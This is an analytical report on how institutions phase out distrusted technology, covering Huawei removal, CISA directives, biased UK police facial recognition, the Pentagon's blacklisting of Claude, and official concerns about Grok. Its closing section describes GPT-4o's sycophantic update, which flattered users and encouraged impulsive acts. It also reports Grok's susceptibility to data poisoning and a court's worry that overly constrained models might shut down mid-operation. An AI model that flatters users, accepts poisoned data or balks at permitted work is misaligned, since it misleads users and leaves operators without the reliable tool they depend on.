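The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, which became law in March 2020, barred carriers from spending certain federal subsidies on equipment that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had listed as a security risk. It also set up the reimbursement programme, usually called "rip and replace". In December 2020 Congress voted $1.9 billion for the programme. Carriers asked for about $5.6 billion and the FCC approved roughly $4.98 billion, so it could pay only about 40 cents for each dollar of approved cost.

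The law gave each carrier a year from its first payment to finish the work, and allowed extensions. But a carrier that received 40% of the cost could not finish unless it found the rest itself. If it replaced only some of its masts, it would have to run two suppliers' equipment side by side. Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chairwoman, warned Congress that some carriers might have to shut down parts of their rural networks. The shortfall also prolonged the use of equipment that the government considered dangerous.

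In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury and repay it by auctioning radio frequencies. The auction raised about $3.5 billion (Stan, 2026, *A US spectrum auction just raised $3.5B*), and the FCC repaid the loan in September 2026 (Krishnan, 2026, *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction*).

Equipment can remain in networks after the loan is repaid. In August 2026 a House investigation found gaps in the federal effort and concluded that Chinese telecoms firms had kept footholds in American networks, according to *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In June 2026, *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech* (Deng, 2026) reported that the FCC was extending its import ban to older Huawei and ZTE models. An earlier ban would have made more sense, since the government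 was already paying carriers to remove such equipment.

Proving removal has also been a problem. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* reports that a company serving Utah admitted it could not confirm it had properly destroyed its foreign equipment, and agreed to pay $11,000. The company may well have scrapped the equipment, but if nobody can trace it, someone may also have resold it and another network could be using it.

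### Later deadlines in Europe

Germany started later and asked for less. In July 2024 the main operators agreed with the government to remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. They have until the end of 2029 to replace the Chinese software that manages the rest of the network, but they may keep Chinese antennas.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed binding rules for the whole EU. Mobile operators would have three years to remove high-risk suppliers' key components after the EU published a list of those suppliers. The European Parliament and member governments first had to approve the proposal, so the three years would not begin straight away.

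### The Pentagon's order to stop using Claude

The US government has also ordered the removal of an AI model. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and its model Claude became the first AI model approved for classified military networks. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to transfer its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). The Pentagon announced the formal designation on 5 March.

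The dispute was about Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. No test had found the model unsafe, and Anthropic contested its designation as a supply-chain risk. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) explains that federal rules define such a risk as a danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. A group of former defence and national security officials called the designation's use against Anthropic a "category error". The Pentagon replied, in effect, that a company puts troops at risk when it restricts how the military can use a critical tool.

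On the day of the announcement, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the military was using Claude in the war in Iran, probably to help analyse intelligence and plan operations, according to ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Reuters later reported that the military was still using it despite the blacklisting.

### Users who did not want to switch

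Many users thought Claude was better than the alternatives. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, one contractor said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Some staff who had used Claude to search large datasets went back to doing parts of the work by hand in Excel. Developers faced losing agents they had built to sift through data.

Getting replacements approved was another obstacle. Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. If so, a user with a six-month deadline would have to go without one for at least six months or get an extension. Saunders had helped the military adopt AI chatbots, so he may have had a reason to emphasise the difficulty, but another contractor also said that recertification could take months.

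Some organisations were much less dependent. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not rely on a single model supplier for any part of its work. Palantir, by contrast, had used Anthropic's coding tool to build parts of Maven, its software for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. One source said Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild some of the software. DoorDash expected similar trouble with a Chinese model embedded in a larger system.

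Some users delayed because they expected the order to be dropped. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Waiting can be sensible. Suppose switching costs $1 million in each direction and the officer sees a 50% chance of a settlement, after which the agency would want Claude back. Switching at once has an expected cost of $1.5 million, because the agency spends $1 million now and has a 50% chance of spending another $1 million to switch back. Waiting has an expected cost of $500,000, if the agency can still switch in time. But if everyone waits and there is no settlement, they may all need the same engineers and certifiers shortly before the deadline.

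### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. On 27 August, six months after the original announcement, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She found that the company's products did not pose a meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order that barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

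On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The court rejected the claim of retaliation. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the decision supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full court.

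After the two rulings, civilian agencies could use Claude again, but the designation for military work remained in effect. Neither ruling establishes how much of the Pentagon's software still relied on Claude when the six months ended.

### What the Claude case can show

The case is good evidence that a large institution can quickly come to depend on an AI model. The first contract was less than eight months old when Hegseth gave his order. By then Claude was used in wartime work and built into software that would take months to rebuild or recertify. The evidence about individual users is weaker, because it comes mostly from anonymous staff and contractors, and those who disliked the order may have been more eager to talk to reporters.

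This case is much weaker evidence about how the Pentagon would respond if an alignment evaluation found that a model deceived its users or sabotaged their work. Staff had little reason to think that Claude had become more dangerous on the day of the order. Many thought the order wasteful, and some expected it to be withdrawn. The case doesn't show whether they would give up a model much faster if they believed it could corrupt their own results, or would trust months of good experience over an evaluator's report, as some of the Shuttle's managers trusted 24 safe flights.

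The Pentagon's behaviour is also hard to interpret. If it feared that Claude might shut down during an operation, a war was a bad time to rely on it, but abandoning a tool that planners were already using could have been more dangerous. A six-month phase-out is consistent with either a real but modest fear or a commercial dispute in which nobody at the Pentagon expected the model to fail.

### Comparing the two removals

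| | Huawei in Britain | Huawei and ZTE in the United States | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | About seven and a half years for 5G | One year from a carrier's first payment, plus extensions | Six months |
| Substitutes | Few suppliers | Few suppliers | Several models, but slow certification |
| Money | Operators pay | Government reimburses smaller carriers | Contractors and agencies rebuild their own tools |
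| Enforcement | Possible fines; unpublished compliance reports | Conditions on funding; FCC investigations | Orders to staff and contract terms, which the courts partly upheld |

Telephone companies need longer than organisations replacing software because they have to send engineers to thousands of sites. US agencies, for example, removed Kaspersky's antivirus software far more quickly. But this does not show that six months was enough to remove Claude. The British government consulted operators about outages and supply before setting its dates, and it still had to move two of them. Hegseth announced his deadline during a public quarrel, and for some systems it was shorter than the estimated time for certification alone.

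Having several substitutes did not let the Pentagon switch quickly. OpenAI agreed to supply classified military networks within hours of Hegseth's announcement, but the Pentagon still had to replace the tools that staff had built with Claude and certify the replacements. If the Pentagon had kept a second model approved and tested for its most important tasks, it could have switched those tasks much sooner. That would have cost money every year, probably for a model that few people used.

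Money affected the American telecoms programme most clearly, because Congress asked carriers to remove equipment long before it funded the work. British operators had no such funding to wait for, which may have encouraged them to start earlier, but they were also much larger than most of the American carriers and could better afford the removal.

Enforcement was probably strongest inside the Pentagon, where one official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Even there, some people delayed and were still using Claude to create new automated workflows during the phase-out, which added to the work of replacing it. Britain avoided much of this problem in its 5G networks by banning new Huawei installations as soon as the order took effect. The Pentagon could have done the same by letting staff run their existing tools for six months but not build new ones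 on Claude.

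## Conditions under which institutions have stopped

Institutions sometimes drop or repair a distrusted system within weeks. Several well-documented cases come from binding operational directives, which are orders from the US Department of Homeland Security that civilian federal agencies must follow by law. The department has used these directives for both easy and hard repairs, so the results can be compared.

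### Kaspersky software

On 13 September 2017 the department ordered agencies to remove products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. In *Written Testimony* to Congress, Manfra (2017), the department's assistant secretary for cybersecurity, cited Kaspersky officials' ties to Russian intelligence, Russian laws that could compel the company to help, and antivirus software's deep access to a computer's files. She called the choice of an antivirus product a decision "ultimately based in trust", and the department no longer trusted Kaspersky. As with Huawei, no software update could have restored that trust, though the department invited the company to reply before removal began.

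CISA's *BOD 17-01* is the text of the order. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is the part of the department that now runs the directives. Agencies had to take three steps:

1. Within 30 days, search their systems and report which Kaspersky products they had found, on how many machines, and how they had looked.
2. Within 60 days, submit a removal plan with a timetable, the costs and any replacement products.
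3. From day 90, start removing the software, and report progress every 30 days until none was left.

The directive on Kaspersky software did not require federal agencies to begin removing it until day 90, and it set no date for finishing. Nextgov's *Kaspersky Software Found at 15% of Federal Agencies* (2017) nevertheless described a "three-month sprint" to scrub the software.

By 14 November, two months after the order, 96 of 102 agencies had reported back, according to Nextgov's *DHS finds Kaspersky software at 15 percent of agencies* (2017). The other six were very small and lacked the staff or money to search, so the department was helping them. Manfra said that about 15% of agencies had found Kaspersky software, though another official told Defense Daily that the figure was 13%. That meant about 14 agencies had software to remove. Most of them had received it as part of a larger security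 package, and MalwareTips' *DHS Official* adds that the vast majority of their computers did not have it. These figures show that agencies searched quickly, but they predate the removal stage, so they don't show how long full removal took.

The order was probably easy to accept because substitutes were available. Many companies sell antivirus software, and Microsoft includes it with Windows. An administrator can usually replace one product with another remotely, without moving files or retraining many staff. The General Services Administration had also dropped Kaspersky from its list of approved vendors that July (Center for Internet Security, *Cyber Alert*, 2017), which would have discouraged new purchases while the department prepared its order.

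The directive also did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, which is much harder to find. It exempted national security systems and certain military and intelligence systems. The case therefore shows that agencies will quickly give up a product that few of them use and all of them can replace, but it is weak evidence about what they would do with a product they needed.

### The list of exploited vulnerabilities

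CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, begun in November 2021, is a better test because it covers software that agencies rely on every day. Under *BOD 22-01*, CISA lists a flaw if it has an entry in the standard public numbering system, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it or tried to, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update from the manufacturer. A laboratory demonstration does not count as evidence. CISA adds a flaw within 24 hours of receiving the evidence.

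Attackers have used fewer than 4% of all known flaws, so the list saves agencies from working on thousands that attackers may never use. Agencies must fix every machine affected by a listed flaw before a deadline. The directive's default was two weeks, or six months for flaws assigned ID numbers before 2021. An agency that can't meet the deadline must take the machine off its network or isolate it.

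CISA does not grant waivers, whereas on the Shuttle the manager who imposed the launch constraint could also waive it. CISA's rule is still slightly flexible, because it asks agencies that are having difficulty to get in touch and discuss how long they need. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

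In 2023, CISA officials Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley reported in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* that federal agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of listed flaws. To measure the list's effect, the security company Bitsight scanned the internet-facing machines of more than a million organisations for about a fifth of the listed flaws, as Edwards (2024) describes in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*.

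| Measure | Listed flaws or federal agencies | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to fix a flaw (Edwards) | 174 days if listed | 621 days if unlisted |
| Average time to fix a flaw (Goldstein and colleagues) | 9 days shorter if listed; 36 days shorter if listed and facing the internet | Unlisted flaws |
| Fall in the share of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more (Goldstein and colleagues) | 72% at federal agencies | 31% at state and local governments and infrastructure operators |
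| Critical flaws with a one-week deadline that were fixed on time (Edwards) | 53.6% at federal agencies | 34.2% elsewhere |

The top two rows differ greatly. Bitsight's figures include many machines that their owners have neglected for years, which lengthens its medians. Goldstein and colleagues don't specify which organisations their average covers. Both sources also have an interest in the result, since CISA runs the list and Bitsight sells security monitoring. In a later summary, CISA stated that organisations fix listed flaws 3.5 times faster. That matches Bitsight's ratio, so it is probably the same measurement rather than independent support.

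### Is it the deadline or the severity?

Listed flaws tend to be more dangerous, so organisations might have fixed them sooner even if they had not been listed. In Bitsight's sample, nearly 60% of listed flaws had the top severity rating, "critical", compared with 30% of unlisted ones. Among listed flaws, the more severe ones were fixed much sooner. Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate* gives Bitsight's median time to fix a listed flaw as 137 days for critical ones, 238 for high and 517 for medium.

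Edwards also compared listed and unlisted flaws of the same severity. Organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times faster than unlisted ones and listed high-severity flaws 1.8 times faster, but there was almost no difference for medium-severity flaws. Severity therefore explains part of the overall gap. The rest may not be due to the list, because attacks make news whether or not CISA lists the flaw, and a listed flaw always has a remedy, while an unlisted one may not.

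Comparing organisations that see the same list is more informative, since only federal agencies have a duty to act on it. On average, federal agencies fixed 63% more of the listed flaws on time than other organisations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. Severity cannot explain the difference in the last row of the table, where every flaw is critical and has the same deadline. But federal agencies may differ in other ways, such as size. Many are large, and Edwards found that organisations with more employees fix flaws faster.

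CISA's figures on long-open flaws help with this because they measure change over time. If, without the directive, federal agencies had improved by 31% as the other bodies did, they would have had 69 long-open flaws left for every 100 at the start. They actually had 28, or 59% fewer. The dashboards and other help that came with the directive may explain some of that further drop. Goldstein and colleagues also don't give the starting levels, and federal agencies may have had more easy repairs to make.

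The binding duty probably made a moderate difference. Even for critical flaws with a one-week deadline, federal agencies were late nearly half the time.

### Too many flaws, too little time

More recent results are worse. Verizon, the telecoms company, studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that they had completely fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full repair rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop, and organisations had more listed flaws to deal with. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that the data predates the surge in AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities, so the workload has probably grown since. (Verizon's medians are much shorter than Bitsight's, but the two companies studied different organisations in different ways.)

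Attackers also often act before a two-week deadline passes. CISA's 2021 directive cited figures showing that when attackers exploit a flaw, they do so within two days of its disclosure half the time and within 28 days three-quarters of the time.

In June 2026 CISA replaced the directive with *BOD 26-04* (2026). Under the new directive, the deadline for fixing a flaw depends on whether the machine is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is on the list, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and how much control they would gain. Agencies have three days to fix the worst flaws and must also check whether someone has already broken in. Low-risk flaws can wait, which is sensible because staff who have to treat every flaw as urgent will fix some of the urgent ones late. The new directive takes full effect by 7 December 2026, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability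 Management* (2026), a law firm's summary.

CISA was already setting very short deadlines in October, when hackers began exploiting critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported on a Tuesday that agencies had until Thursday to install the updates. CISA needed evidence that attackers were using the flaws, but it acted before the extent of the damage was known. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that it was still unclear how many attacks had succeeded.

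### Equipment that no update can fix

An older directive required harder repairs. In 2015 the department told agencies to fix critical flaws in their internet-facing systems within 30 days after its scans found them. GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) found that agencies were meeting the deadline 87% of the time by 2017. Over four years they fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 such flaws on time, or 69%. Officials blamed a later dip on a 35-day government shutdown.

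In 2016 the department gave agencies 45 days to deal with urgent flaws in firewalls and other network equipment. Smart Cities Dive, summarising GAO's findings, reports that only half of the agencies had done so within six months and that the work took two years. Some devices were so old that agencies had to replace them, and others needed changes to their default settings. The department gave the same agencies similar deadlines both times, so the difficulty of the repair probably explains much of the difference. The amount of work may also explain some of it, because the 2016 directive covered more than 11,000 devices.

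CISA allowed far more time when it returned to the problem on 5 February 2026. Its new directive covers "edge" devices, such as routers and firewalls, that connect an agency's network to the internet and that no longer receive security updates from their manufacturers. A fact sheet published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, warns that state-backed hackers use such devices to get into networks and stay there. Particle.news' *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace Unsupported Edge Devices* gives the timetable:

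| Time from the order | Date | What agencies must have done |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | May 2026 | Listed their unsupported devices |
| 12 months | February 2027 | Removed those already past support |
| 18 months | August 2027 | Replaced all the unsupported devices they had identified |
| 24 months | February 2028 | Set up a continuous search for more |

If a device is running outdated software but its manufacturer still supports it, the agency must update it immediately. Separating quick repairs from slow replacements should keep the replacements from delaying the repairs, which a single 45-day deadline could not do.

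### Six possible conditions

Six conditions seem likely to help an institution stop using a system or repair it promptly. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | Best comparison | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A ready substitute or repair | Software flaws and old network equipment, under directives from one department | Fairly good |
| A duty with a date | Federal agencies and other organisations, facing the same listed flaws | Fairly good, though other help came with the duty |
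| Visible harm | Listed flaws used in ransomware and other listed flaws | Fairly good for speed, but removal can happen without it |
| Money | Kaspersky software and Huawei equipment in the United States | Weak, because the cases differ in many ways |
| An authority outside the operating unit | None that separates the authority from the duty | A plausible story |
| Public reporting of compliance | None | A plausible story |

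A ready substitute may be the most important condition for stopping. Western governments stopped trusting both Kaspersky and Huawei because of their ties to foreign states, but Britain gave its operators more than seven years to remove Huawei from their 5G networks. CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities can't be used to judge how well deadlines work when no remedy exists, because CISA only lists flaws that have one.

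Requiring an agency to act by a set date seems to help even without penalties. This may be partly because an agency that does nothing is then visibly in breach, whereas without a date it can always say it is still working on the problem. It is less clear whether shorter deadlines produce faster repairs. Edwards found that organisations mostly fix flaws with shorter deadlines sooner, but CISA tends to give those deadlines to more urgent flaws. The edge-device directive will be a useful test because it sets firm dates for equipment that is slow to replace.

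Visible harm can prompt institutions to act. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after a second crash. Bitsight's data offers a better comparison because it covers listed flaws with the same deadline. Organisations fixed the flaws that criminals were known to use for ransomware about 2.5 times faster on average. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, so managers can easily picture the damage. But the Kaspersky order did not depend on visible harm. Reuters' *About 15 percent of U.S. agencies detected Kaspersky software on networks* (2017) reports that Manfra told Congress the department did "not currently have conclusive evidence" of any breach caused by the software. An authority can therefore act on distrust alone, at least when acting is cheap.

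Funding probably matters only when the replacement is expensive. The Department of Homeland Security offered agencies no extra money to remove Kaspersky software and advised technology managers to consult their finance officers. A funding gap delayed American carriers' removal of Huawei equipment, which fits this theory, but that equipment would have taken longer to replace than antivirus software regardless of who paid.

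An outside authority has an advantage over operators such as the military services that fly the Osprey, because it doesn't lose service when the system stops running. But being outside is not enough, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let Davis-Besse keep running. Homeland Security's power to give orders may matter more, though no case here shows what agencies would have done if their own managers had set the same deadlines. FCW's *DHS grapples with cyber enforcement* (2019) reports that other agencies were sceptical when the department began using that power.

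There is no good evidence on the effect of public reporting. CISA publishes the list and some totals, but each agency reports its own progress to CISA, which sends an annual summary to senior officials. Independent checks may matter more than publicity. The department used its own scans to confirm repairs under the 2015 directive, but GAO found that it did not consistently check what agencies reported under other directives.

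CISA could test whether publicity helps by publishing the on-time repair rates of a random half of the agencies and checking whether those agencies improve faster than the rest. It would need to delay publication to avoid showing attackers which agencies have the most unrepaired machines.

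## AI products kept in use after adverse tests

Users of an AI product sometimes want to keep the behaviour that testers object to, whereas few organisations want to keep a security flaw, even if installing the update is a chore. Detectives may prefer face-matching software that suggests more suspects, even if more of them are wrong, and many people enjoy a chatbot that flatters them. In the cases below, people who had not built the AI helped decide whether it stayed in use.

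### How British police search for faces

British police use retrospective facial recognition to identify people after a crime. An officer submits a picture, perhaps from a doorbell camera, and the software compares it with about 19 million photographs of people police have previously detained. It scores each pair for similarity and returns the photographs above a set threshold. A trained operator and then an investigator are supposed to check the results by eye. According to *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026), forces made nearly 20,000 of these searches in 2021 and 85,000 in 2022, after an upgrade to the matching algorithm.

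The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had bought the algorithm from a German company, Cognitec. The ministry commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports that testers used pictures of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 real custody photographs. They ran 3,513 searches in which the database contained a picture of the volunteer, so the software should have found them. They ran another 3,914 with no picture of the volunteer in the database, so anyone the software returned was a false match.

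| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, all searches | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. The 0.04% figure for white people probably rests on a single false match, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the gap between the groups is far too large to be due to chance.

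Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed more than nine in ten false matches and lost fewer than two correct ones per hundred searches. However, the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed. Blurred CCTV pictures tend to score lower even when the match is correct, so a high threshold probably loses more correct matches in police use than it did in the test. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test one, which gives the software many more chances to find a stranger who looks similar.

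A false match endangers somebody in the database who resembles the suspect. To estimate who that would be, the National Physical Laboratory weighted its results to reflect the people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 9% of the people wrongly returned as the top match, but about 1% of arrests in the groups tested. White men made up 29% of these false matches and 69% of arrests. These shares are only a rough guide because the test database, unlike the real one, held equal numbers from each group.

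### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Wilding and Boffey, who saw internal documents, report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the technology was biased. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces nationally, ordered a higher match threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned any possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the order the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads and, according to the documents, that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit".

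Those percentages count possible matches, whether or not they were the right person. About 42 of every 100 searches gave officers a lead only at the lower threshold. The forces complained about the number of leads, but that number doesn't show how many led to the offender. If 20 of the 42 did, the higher threshold meant missing many offenders, but if only two did, it mostly spared officers wasted work and innocent people suspicion.

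The council and the Home Office refused to tell the reporters what threshold police now use, but published figures give some indication. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that the operational setting gives an over 99% chance of finding a person who is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the chance is that high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the error rates are clearly unequal. In the year to March 2026, 74% of 291,341 searches returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary of official inspection findings written by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software. That is higher than the share before police raised the threshold, if they counted matches the same way in both periods.

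The Home Office published the test in December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs learned of the bias. A deputy commissioner at the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

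### Relying on officers to catch mistakes

Police forces argued that the bias posed little risk because a person decides whether to act on a match. The Home Office likewise said that trained officers carefully review the results. Police responded to the test by reissuing their guidance and reminding staff of these checks, which were already in place. Protecting innocent people therefore depended on officers catching the software's mistakes, much as the 737 MAX's safety had depended on its pilots.

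In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. Facial recognition software had matched CCTV footage of another man of South Asian heritage with Choudhury's photograph, which police had only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Choudhury offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day, but police held him for nearly ten hours.

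Thames Valley Police, which investigated the burglary, apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful, saying that its officers had compared the faces themselves. It admitted to Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias" in the software. An officer still saw no need to raise the case as a lesson for the wider organisation because the technology was already under review "at a strategic level", but the reviewers needed exactly this kind of evidence.

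One arrest doesn't show how often the checks fail. According to the police documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025, although some suspects may never learn that software picked them out. Better evidence came a year later from the police inspectorate, which the Home Office had asked to examine the system. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), relaying the Guardian's coverage, quotes the inspectors' finding that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead. The inspectors also found that others did too little to corroborate matches before acting on them, and that in a small number of cases officers took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on a match. The police chiefs' council replied that it was pleased inspectors had recognised the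 technology's "exciting possibilities" and that it remained committed to responsible use.

The long-term fix is a new algorithm, which the Home Office says police can use at settings with no significant bias. In December 2025, the Home Office expected to start operational tests early in 2026. In its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026), ministers said that forces could start adopting the algorithm in 2027. At roughly 25,000 searches a month, police will have run well over half a million searches by then since abandoning the higher threshold.

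Keeping the software was defensible, because it gives police leads they might otherwise lack and the checks catch some of its mistakes. Going back to the old threshold for all crimes is harder to defend. Police could have kept the low threshold for murder and rape, where failing to find the offender does the most harm, and used the higher one for burglary. They could also have recorded what became of each lead, and would have learned within months how many were useful. Police can also pause the use of a system. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) notes that Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition, which scans passers-by in real time, after identifying possible accuracy and bias problems.

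### Grok in the US government

Several groups of US officials examined Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, before the Pentagon agreed to use it in classified systems. Much of what the public knows about their conclusions comes from unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026).

| Who examined Grok | When | What they reportedly concluded |
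|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | November 2024 | It had particular security problems that other models, including Claude, did not |
| The Pentagon's AI office | During the Biden administration | Its training data was hard to trace, its safeguards were weak, and xAI had done too little to look for vulnerabilities |
| The Pentagon's responsible AI team | Before February 2026 | Its safety problems raised doubts about whether it met government ethics and standards |
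| A team at the General Services Administration (GSA) | By February 2026 | It showed a broad tendency towards "unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" |

People who had reviewed Grok for the government also said it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model by feeding it false or manipulated data. This vulnerability would be serious in intelligence work, where adversaries have strong reasons to exploit it.

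xAI's business with the government had meanwhile grown unevenly. In July 2025, shortly after Grok had praised Hitler in public, xAI announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, reported. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic won contracts of the same kind. The outburst apparently cost xAI a different government contract, according to Belanger (2025), in *US government agency drops Grok after MechaHitler backlash, report says*.

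xAI and the Pentagon agreed to use Grok in classified systems in February 2026, while the Pentagon was threatening to drop Claude. xAI accepted the terms on lawful use that Anthropic had refused, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The Pentagon therefore had a strong reason to want Grok that had little to do with its test results. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI strategist, told The Wall Street Journal that he did not consider Grok and Claude "peers in performance".

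Futurism's *Dark Horse* reports that concerns about Grok reached Ed Forst, the head of GSA, which runs much of the government's purchasing. GSA kept Grok on the list from which federal agencies can buy, and an official said the agency had followed established procedures. But largely because of safety concerns, GSA had not made Grok available on USAi, a site where federal employees can experiment with different models, although the site displayed xAI's logo.

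Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, resigned that month, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. A Pentagon spokesman said the department was "excited" to have xAI and looked forward to deploying Grok on GenAI.mil, its official AI platform.

The earlier findings did not settle whether the Pentagon's plan was safe. The NSA's review was more than a year old, and xAI had since released newer models. GSA's criticism concerned "unguarded" versions of Grok, and the Pentagon could add safeguards. Some uses are also much less risky than others. For example, officials had found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is helpful in a war game and need not involve sensitive files.

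Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, therefore had good reason to ask Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a March letter whether the Pentagon had tested Grok itself, and whether it had required xAI to fix the problems that the NSA and GSA had found. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* describes a demand by more than 30 organisations to bar Grok from federal use. The reported findings don't justify a complete ban, which would also rule out the war games. To use Grok for intelligence analysis, though, the Pentagon would need evidence that its own version resists manipulation, which xAI's agreement to the contract terms does not provide.

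### GPT-4o's faulty update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew one version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model since 2024, because of a fault. It removed the whole model from ChatGPT that August for other reasons.

The fault was sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI finished releasing an update to the model on 25 April, and users soon posted examples of the model praising terrible ideas. OpenAI said the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

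In a public explanation on 2 May, OpenAI said that its routine tests had looked good and that the small number of users in a trial had liked the update. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh their impression against the favourable results. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

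The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured, in effect, whether users liked the model. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers, and people often prefer agreeable answers. Only the testers were likely to notice that users might like the model for bad reasons.

A trial can also miss rare harm. Suppose that in a given week the flattery leads one user in 100,000 to do something seriously damaging, such as stopping a necessary medicine. A trial with 50,000 users would have about a 60% chance of including no such case. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time, so at the same rate a full release would harm about 5,000 people a week.

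The testers' unease was an informal warning, and OpenAI itself made the adverse finding over the following weekend. It first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on 28 April it began restoring the earlier version. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics are good.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

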